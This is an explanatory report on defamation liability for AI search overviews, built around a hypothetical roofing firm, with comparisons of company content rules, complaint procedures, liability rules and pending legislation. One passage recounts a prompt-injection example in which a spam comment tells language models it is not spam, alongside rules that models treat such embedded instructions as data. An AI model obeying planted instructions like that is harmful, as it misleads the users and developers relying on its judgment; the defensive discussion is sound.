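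Denying a claim helps most when the user already believes it, as someone who searches for "Pellbrook Roofing fraud conviction" may. The operator can safely deny the conviction, because the newspaper report names a different firm in a different town, but not the lost deposit, because it doesn't know what happened to the £900. A false denial would send customers to a dishonest roofer and imply that the forum member had lied, which might itself be defamatory.

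Saying "no reliable source supports this" is often more accurate than saying "this is false". OpenAI seems to recognise the difference. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the company updated its rules in August 2026 to clarify how its models should handle "false or unsupported premises".

### Refusing to answer

A refusal makes most sense for a chatbot, which can't fall back on a list of links, and for requests where any useful answer would be dangerous, such as instructions for making a weapon. The user at least knows that something is missing. But a refusal such as "I can't discuss the allegations against Pellbrook Roofing" reveals that there are allegations, and the user may imagine something worse than the actual complaint, which is about a late roof.

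If operators become too cautious, firms that have done nothing wrong may also lose out. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that answer engines will stop naming businesses they can't clearly identify, though this is a commentator's forecast and not a measurement. Pellbrook would be an obvious candidate for omission because it shares half its name with a convicted man's company. If an answer engine left it out of a list of nearby roofers, the firm would have no sentence to complain about and might never discover why it was losing customers.

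### Does filtering make the operator an editor?

Some people object that an operator that decides which sources to believe stops being a search engine and becomes an editor, with a newspaper's power over what people read and perhaps its liability. Operators have often defended themselves by pointing out that they don't choose what the web contains, and filtering for reliable sources weakens that defence.

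An operator that summarizes search results is already editing, because a summary has to give some pages more weight than others. If the operator has no policy for this, the model still weights the pages, but nobody has thought about how it should.

Google partly accepts this reply in its rules. *Maximize access to information* says that Google removes ordinary web results only in very limited circumstances, but applies stricter policies to Search features because users may think they are more credible. It also says that objectionable results don't reflect Google's opinions, which is easier to believe of a link than of a paragraph that Google's model wrote.

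This suggests strict rules for the answer and looser ones for the links below it. Someone who wants the forum thread can then still find it through search. The objection still has some force because a single filter at Google affects more than two billion people, while a newspaper that ignores a true story has competitors that may print it. So an operator should publish its criteria and let the owner of an excluded page appeal.

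### What the published rules require

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all publish rules relevant to these choices, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's cover everything their models do, not just search.

| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main documents | Content policies, with entries dated 2022 to 2024; AI guide, May 2025 | Model Spec, October 2025 version | Claude's constitution, January 2026 |
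| Unreliable pages | Demote or exclude spam; higher standards for health and money | Don't obey instructions found in them | Treat them sceptically, and don't automatically obey their instructions |
| Harmful claims | Stricter rules for features than for links | Hateful or extremist material only with critical or factual context | Don't mislead, even with true statements |
| When something is left out | Show links instead of an answer | Disclose anything removed because of local law | Be open about not fully helping |

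Google's rules are the most specific about topics, but it is hard to tell which apply to overviews. Google states in its AI guide that overviews follow the overall policies for Search and "some of" the policies for features, but it doesn't list which. The general list for features bans harassment and dangerous advice but has no entry for unproven accusations, so Pellbrook would probably have to make a legal complaint.

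OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires models to treat instructions inside web pages and quoted text as information. In one of its examples, a developer asks a model whether a comment is spam. The comment advertises a cryptocurrency and includes a note to language models that it is definitely not spam. The model should still classify it as spam. The rule covers only instructions, and a forum post that accuses a roofer contains none, so the model still has to decide whether to believe it.

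OpenAI also limits the excuse that the model is only summarizing. Its models may translate or summarize most restricted or sensitive material that a user pastes in, because the user already has it, but they may not use a web address or title from the user to fetch such material. A search answer belongs with the second case, since it gives people text they didn't have. The exception concerns things like dangerous instructions and private data, so it wouldn't settle the Pellbrook complaint, but the same reasoning applies well there.

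Naming the source isn't enough when an answer quotes propaganda. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a piece of extremist propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites and for an explanation of why it is harmful. A good answer identifies the quotation as propaganda and explains why it is dehumanizing. An answer that only notes that the slogan was common in the 1930s breaks OpenAI's rule.

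Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) classes search results as "conversational inputs", which Claude, the company's model, should judge on their reliability. It also directs Claude to avoid creating false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements. By that standard, an answer that reports the lost deposit but leaves out the satisfied customer could be dishonest even though every word is accurate. The constitution adds that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, which counts against refusing every question about a firm's honesty.

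Anthropic and Google also treat official opinion differently. Anthropic wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence even where that conflicts with scientific or government bodies, while Google's rule for features excludes content that contradicts the medical consensus. Anthropic's approach makes it easier for Claude to support a minority view that turns out to be right, but it depends more on the model's judgment, which is harder for outsiders to check than a fixed rule.

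All these documents describe what the companies want. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that its Model Spec is partly a target, not a claim that its models already behave this way perfectly. Audits are better evidence of what users get.

### Handling a complaint about a generated sentence

Suppose Pellbrook's owner complains that an overview falsely said she had been convicted of fraud. If the claim were on a web page, she could send the address and a reviewer could open it. But a generated sentence has no address, and the system may write something different when the reviewer repeats the search.

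The operator should therefore record its answers as it gives them, along with the query, the date, the model version and the pages the model read. A company that indexes the web could easily store this much text. With 5 trillion searches a year, overviews on 42% of them and about 400 bytes of text in each overview, the text would fill roughly 840 terabytes a year. Privacy is a more serious concern, because searches can reveal illnesses and debts, but the operator could keep the answers without the users' identities and delete them after a fixed period. Meanwhile, the owner should save a screenshot, as the Munich publishers did.

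Next, a reviewer compares the sentence with the recorded pages. What they find should determine the remedy.

| Sentence in the overview | What the pages show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Its owner has a conviction for fraud. | The report concerns Pellbrook Roofcare | Block the claim and correct it |
| It changes its name to avoid refunds. | No page mentions this | Block the claim |
| It takes deposits and disappears. | One post alleges this and another member had a good experience | Attribute the claim and add the reply, or withhold the overview |

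The reviewer can resolve the first two complaints without investigating whether Pellbrook is honest. The third is harder. The operator could ask the owner for evidence, such as a refund receipt. If she has none, attributing the claim to its source is a reasonable compromise, though she may still be able to sue over it.

The operator then has to block the claim, not just its wording. A filter for "conviction for fraud" would miss "run by a convicted fraudster" and "the director went to prison for cheating customers". A better system would store the firm's identity and the false claim, then have a second model check whether each new answer about the firm makes that claim in any words. It must also let through corrections such as "Pellbrook Roofing's owner is not the man who was convicted". The block should have a review date because the claim could later become true.

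James Keene's lawsuit shows why wording matters, if his allegations are true. Bot Mutiny reports that Keene says he was falsely described as having a life sentence in May 2025 and told Google that this was wrong. According to his complaint, an overview in June 2026 again said he had a life sentence without parole, this time in Butner, North Carolina. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

According to Search Engine Journal's *How to remove negative content from Google before AI answers cite it*, AI systems frequently cite copies of a page that has been taken down, and Google may keep showing the old snippet for weeks. An operator that has accepted a complaint about a page should look for copies itself, since it has the index and the person who complained doesn't.

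Finally, the operator should test whether the block works. The liver searches show why the tests need to include abbreviations and rewordings. Google acknowledges that AI Mode may answer "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" differently, so a tester should also try both friendly and hostile questions about Pellbrook. No list of phrases will be complete. Google reports that 15% of each day's searches are new to it, or about 2 billion a day at 5 trillion searches a year.

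Testers also need to repeat each search. If the false claim appears in one answer out of twenty, a single search has a 95% chance of missing it, 20 searches have a 36% chance, and it takes about 60 to bring the chance below 5%. These figures assume that the system writes a new answer each time, so a tester who keeps getting a stored copy learns very little. The operator should rerun the tests whenever it changes the model.

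Users who saw the original sentence still won't know that it was wrong. Stan Ventures, a search-marketing agency, describes a case in which an overview made false claims about a doctor, Ed Hope. Later text was vaguer but still hinted at wrongdoing, suggesting that the controversy might involve a brand deal or that the name might belong to a fictional character, and it never acknowledged the mistake. For Pellbrook, the operator could show a dated correction on searches for the firm's name for a few months, stating that an earlier overview had confused the firm with Pellbrook Roofcare. The correction would introduce some readers to the fraud case, so the owner should decide whether she wants it.

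## Which rule of liability would work best?

Suppose an AI overview falsely accuses Pellbrook Roofing, and the firm loses £20,000 of work before the operator corrects it. Somebody has to bear that loss, and lawmakers or courts could choose among four rules:

- Under immunity, the operator is never liable for a generated answer, just as American operators generally aren't liable for links.
- Under a notice rule, it is liable only if it keeps showing an accusation after receiving a complaint with evidence that the accusation is false.
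- Under a negligence rule, it is liable if it didn't take reasonable care in designing and testing its system.
- Under strict liability, it is liable for every unlawful statement from the first showing, however careful it was, as if it had written the sentence itself.

| Rule | Quotation | Restatement | Merger | Invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Pellbrook, unless it can find and sue the forum member | Pellbrook, unless it can find and sue the forum member | Pellbrook | Pellbrook |
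| Notice | Pellbrook until it sends evidence, then the operator | Pellbrook until it sends evidence, then the operator | Pellbrook until it complains, then the operator | Pellbrook until it complains, then the operator |
| Negligence | Usually Pellbrook | The operator, if stating one anonymous post as fact was careless | The operator, if a reasonable check would have caught it | The operator, if a reasonable check would have caught it |
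| Strict liability | The operator | The operator | The operator | The operator |

After a justified complaint, every rule except immunity can make the operator pay. The rules differ mainly in how they treat the loss of customers before Pellbrook complains. Pellbrook could take months to complain, because its owner has little reason to search online for whether her own firm is a scam.

### Control, knowledge and profit

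The operator chooses the model, writes its instructions and determines whether an overview appears at all. Pellbrook controls none of this, which is a good reason to hold the operator liable for mergers and inventions. With a quotation, the operator only chose to show words that the forum member wrote.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For a merged claim, this is the operator, which can check its answer against the pages. But the operator can't easily find out whether Pellbrook kept a deposit. Pellbrook has the bank records and the forum member knows what happened, so for that claim it makes more sense not to require the operator to act until Pellbrook sends its evidence.

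The operator also earns money from its answers, and users save time, while Pellbrook gets nothing from an overview that accuses it. Strict liability would spread the cost of mistakes across the whole business, much as insurance does. On its own, though, this argument would also make operators liable for libel on the pages they link to, since they profit from links too, and few people want that.

Whether Pellbrook can sue anybody else matters more. The forum member may be hard to find but does exist. If the system invented a claim or created it by merging sources, only the operator can answer for it, as the Munich court recognised.

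The main argument against strict liability is that it punishes only one kind of mistake. An operator that repeats a false warning has to pay the firm, but a customer who loses £900 because the operator suppressed a true warning can't sue. The operator's safest policy is therefore to drop true criticism along with false. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* explains that the US Supreme Court worried about this in *New York Times v. Sullivan*. Fear of damages leads people to hold back anything that might conceivably be unlawful, and even a failed lawsuit is a burden.

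### What would checking cost?

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, deciding a case about a runaway barge, reasoned that a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size.

Hand's comparison works for generated answers too. Take 1,000 overviews that each accuse a named firm of something, and assume the following:

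- Ten of them make an accusation that appears in none of their sources.
- Each of those ten costs the accused firm £50 on average, because one reader in 20 would otherwise have given it a job worth £1,000 in profit.
- A program that compares an overview with its sources costs half a penny per overview and catches eight of the ten.
- The program also wrongly flags 5% of the accurate overviews, or about 50.
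- An accurate overview is worth £18 to its reader on average, because it saves one reader in 50 from losing a £900 deposit.
- A person could check an overview perfectly in three minutes, at a cost of £1.

The operator can drop each overview the program flags or replace it with a quotation from the source. Assume that reading the quotation takes the user extra time worth 30p.

| Precaution | Harm to firms prevented | Cost of checking | Loss to users | Net benefit |
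|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program checks, operator drops flagged overviews | £400 | £5 | £900 | −£505 |
| Program checks, operator quotes the source instead | £400 | £5 | £15 | £380 |
| A person checks every overview | £500 | £1,000 | £0 | −£500 |

The price of the program hardly matters, since neither of the first two results would change sign if it cost ten times as much. Using the program does more good than harm only if users lose less than about £8 each time it blocks an accurate overview.

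The £50 is arguably too high, because another roofer gets the job that Pellbrook loses. Even at £25, though, quoting the source would still be the best of the three options.

Strict liability would lead the operator to run the program, since £5 of checking avoids £400 of damages. But the operator wouldn't pay the £900 that users lose when it drops accurate overviews, so the law would give it no reason to quote the source instead. Immunity would give it no legal reason to run the program. Under a negligence rule, a court could find that skipping a halfpenny check was careless without expecting the operator to hire people to read every overview.

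Complaints can make human review worthwhile. Suppose one complaint in three is justified and, without a review, the operator would show each false overview another 30 times. A £5 review would prevent £500 of harm on average. So it makes sense for a program to check accusations before anyone sees them and for a person to check them after a complaint.

### Volokh's notice-and-blocking duty

Eugene Volokh's *Large Libel Models?* proposes a version of the notice rule for American law. He argues that a company may meet the actual malice test if it learns its software is making a particular false statement and refuses to act.

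In *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* (The Volokh Conspiracy), Volokh writes that a company could comply by checking its model's output against a list of claims it knows to be false. The filter would make mistakes, but the company would only have to take reasonable steps. If the company says even this is impossible, Volokh wants it to prove that.

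He compares the company to a newspaper reporter who is told that the subject of a story was never convicted. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a newspaper whose staff hadn't listened to tapes that might have disproved its story. He also compares the company to a bookshop that keeps selling a book after learning that it is libellous.

Volokh is inclined to make an exception when an AI accurately reports an accusation from a credible source and the accused person disputes it. The company shouldn't have to investigate who is right. The exception would protect an overview based on a newspaper's report. It might not apply to Pellbrook's complaint, because an anonymous forum post is a much weaker source.

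Under notice-and-blocking, the firm bears every loss until it complains, so Volokh also considers claims for negligent design, which private individuals and ordinary firms can bring. The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* describes how he asked ChatGPT in 2023 for law professors who had been convicted of crimes. ChatGPT said that one had faced allegations of plagiarism, then withdrew the claim when he asked for more details. A company could automatically ask its model for more details about an accusation before showing it to anyone.

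In The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, Volokh worries that if AI companies are liable, juries will misjudge technical evidence, companies will limit what their AIs write about real people, and start-ups won't be able to afford insurance. But he points out that the law doesn't exempt makers of driverless cars from liability in order to encourage innovation, and he leaves open whether damage to a reputation should count for less than a physical injury.

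### Standard practices and human employees

Some American scholars think it makes little sense to ask what a machine knew or intended, and that doing so may leave nobody liable. They would hold a company liable only if it hadn't followed standard practices for reducing false statements. These might include having the machine draw on sources instead of memory, and correcting persistent errors after complaints. A company that followed them wouldn't be liable, so it wouldn't need to remove all criticism.

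How well a negligence rule works would depend largely on who sets the standard of care. According to the law firm Benesch, the court in *Walters v. OpenAI* found no negligence after an expert testified that OpenAI led the industry in reducing mistakes of this kind. If courts compare companies only with each other, the most careful company will always win, even if the whole industry is careless. American courts can demand more than an industry's usual practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios even though most other owners didn't carry them either.

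Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders want companies to answer for an AI's statements as they would for an employee's. Their essay on Schneier on Security cites Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline then refused. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but it lost. Schneier and Sanders ask why companies would hire human writers if AI cost less and excused them from liability for mistakes. They accept that liability could make some AI lawyers and doctors unprofitable.

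Their argument is persuasive for mergers, because an employer would have to answer for a researcher who confused two roofers. But a search operator can't check Pellbrook's accounts the way Air Canada could check its own fares. The comparison also doesn't necessarily lead to strict liability. An American publisher usually isn't liable when its human writer takes care but still makes a mistake about a private firm, so treating AI the same way there would mean a negligence rule.

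### The case for immunity or a lighter rule

Volokh thinks the best argument for immunity is that an AI's answer is a first attempt at research, which the user can then check. The law similarly protects people who mistakenly report a suspected crime to the police, because the police will investigate. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory*, he rejects this comparison because many users stop at the answer. For example, a patient who reads that a doctor committed malpractice can choose another doctor without checking the claim. Legal privileges like the one for police reports also come with safeguards, such as punishment for deliberate lies and a chance for the accused person to reply. Experiments and browsing data support Volokh's doubts, since they show that most readers of generated answers don't open the links.

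Mike Masnick, a long-standing defender of Section 230, thinks its real benefit is that courts can dismiss bad cases early. In Techdirt's *Section 230*, he criticizes an August 2026 ruling by the Ninth Circuit that the statute is only a defence against liability and doesn't protect companies from being sued. He was writing about social media platforms, but a search operator could also face thousands of weak claims. A court could dismiss many of these without immunity by requiring the claimant to file the overview with the complaint and the operator to file the pages it used. It could then dismiss any claim that the overview merged or invented content if the pages disprove it.

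*AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law*, from the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, proposes a lighter rule. It would keep Section 230 in place unless the claimant identified the exact prompt and output, explained why the statement was false, and showed actual harm, and the company then failed to act within a reasonable time. The company would also escape liability if the user had supplied the accusation in the prompt.

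That last condition makes sense when someone tricks a chatbot into libelling a neighbour. In search it could excuse too much, because a worried customer who types "Pellbrook Roofing scam" has also put the accusation in the prompt. And Pellbrook may not know the exact prompt, since other people typed it.

The torts scholar John Goldberg thinks there is more reason to fear too little liability than too much. In a review of Volokh's article for Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, he notes that victims often won't know who read a false statement, so they will struggle to prove that it harmed them. He also expected Congress to protect AI companies after a few court defeats, as it protected internet companies in 1996. Congress doesn't appear to have done so as of early December 2026.

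ORF Middle East, a research institute, rejects both blanket immunity and full liability in favor of a test that considers factors such as the operator's control over the output, the sensitivity of the subject and the response to complaints. The institute is right that a claim about fraud deserves more care than a poem, but with so many factors, operators would find it hard to know in advance what they have to do.

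### Different rules for different answers

Using two of the four rules would probably work best. For mergers and inventions, the operator should be liable from the first time the sentence is shown. The operator controls the sentence, can check it easily, and is the only party the firm can sue. Strict liability does less damage here than elsewhere because the operator can avoid it by sticking to what the source wrote, without dropping the criticism.

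The notice rule is better for a quotation that names its source. The operator would pay only if it kept repeating an accusation after receiving good evidence that the accusation was false. An accurate restatement should get the same protection if it attributes the claim to its source. Without that condition, the operator would have no legal reason to include an attribution such as "a forum member complained".

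This solution has its own problems. Courts would have to determine when a paraphrase has become a new claim, for example when "two customers allege" turns into "customers report". Pellbrook would still lose some customers to an accurate quotation of a false post, and could blame only the forum member. The First Amendment also rules out liability without fault in many American defamation cases. The closest equivalent in those cases would be a negligence rule that treats failing to compare an accusation with its sources as careless.

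### Pending legislation

As of early December 2026, no legislature appears to have passed a law that settles who pays for a false statement in a generated answer. The most relevant American proposal is a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn that would repeal Section 230. It would also require AI developers to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm, make them share liability with the companies that deploy their systems, and let people sue (Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*). In October 2026 a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to claim damages from developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

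The Algorithm Accountability Act would add a duty of care to Section 230, but only for certain social media platforms, so it probably wouldn't cover AI overviews. The House version went to committee the day it was introduced in November 2025, and Congress Docket's *Algorithm Accountability Act* (2025) lists no action since.

Congress has already adopted a notice rule for some images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, requires platforms to remove sexual images published without consent within 48 hours of a complaint. The NO FAKES Act of 2026 would create a similar procedure for AI copies of a person's voice or appearance, with penalties for deceptive complaints. The bill had not advanced past introduction as of August, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). Neither measure covers false sentences, which would also be harder to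 block than images because a model can reword them.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a US Senate draft that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The negotiators hadn't published a text by mid-September. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that California enacted two laws that month on certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. Those laws might indirectly help courts apply a negligence rule, because an independent evaluation could show whether an operator had tested its system properly.

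In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. The EU's new Product Liability Directive doesn't cover damage to reputation. Britain's new powers over AI-generated content don't extend to defamation either.

American defamation law also comes mostly from the states, so federal plans to override state AI laws could matter to a firm like Pellbrook. The Senate draft would override them, and a bipartisan House draft would stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Ordinary libel law applies to everyone and doesn't target AI, so it would probably survive the House version. Whether it would survive the Senate version would depend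 on the bill's wording.
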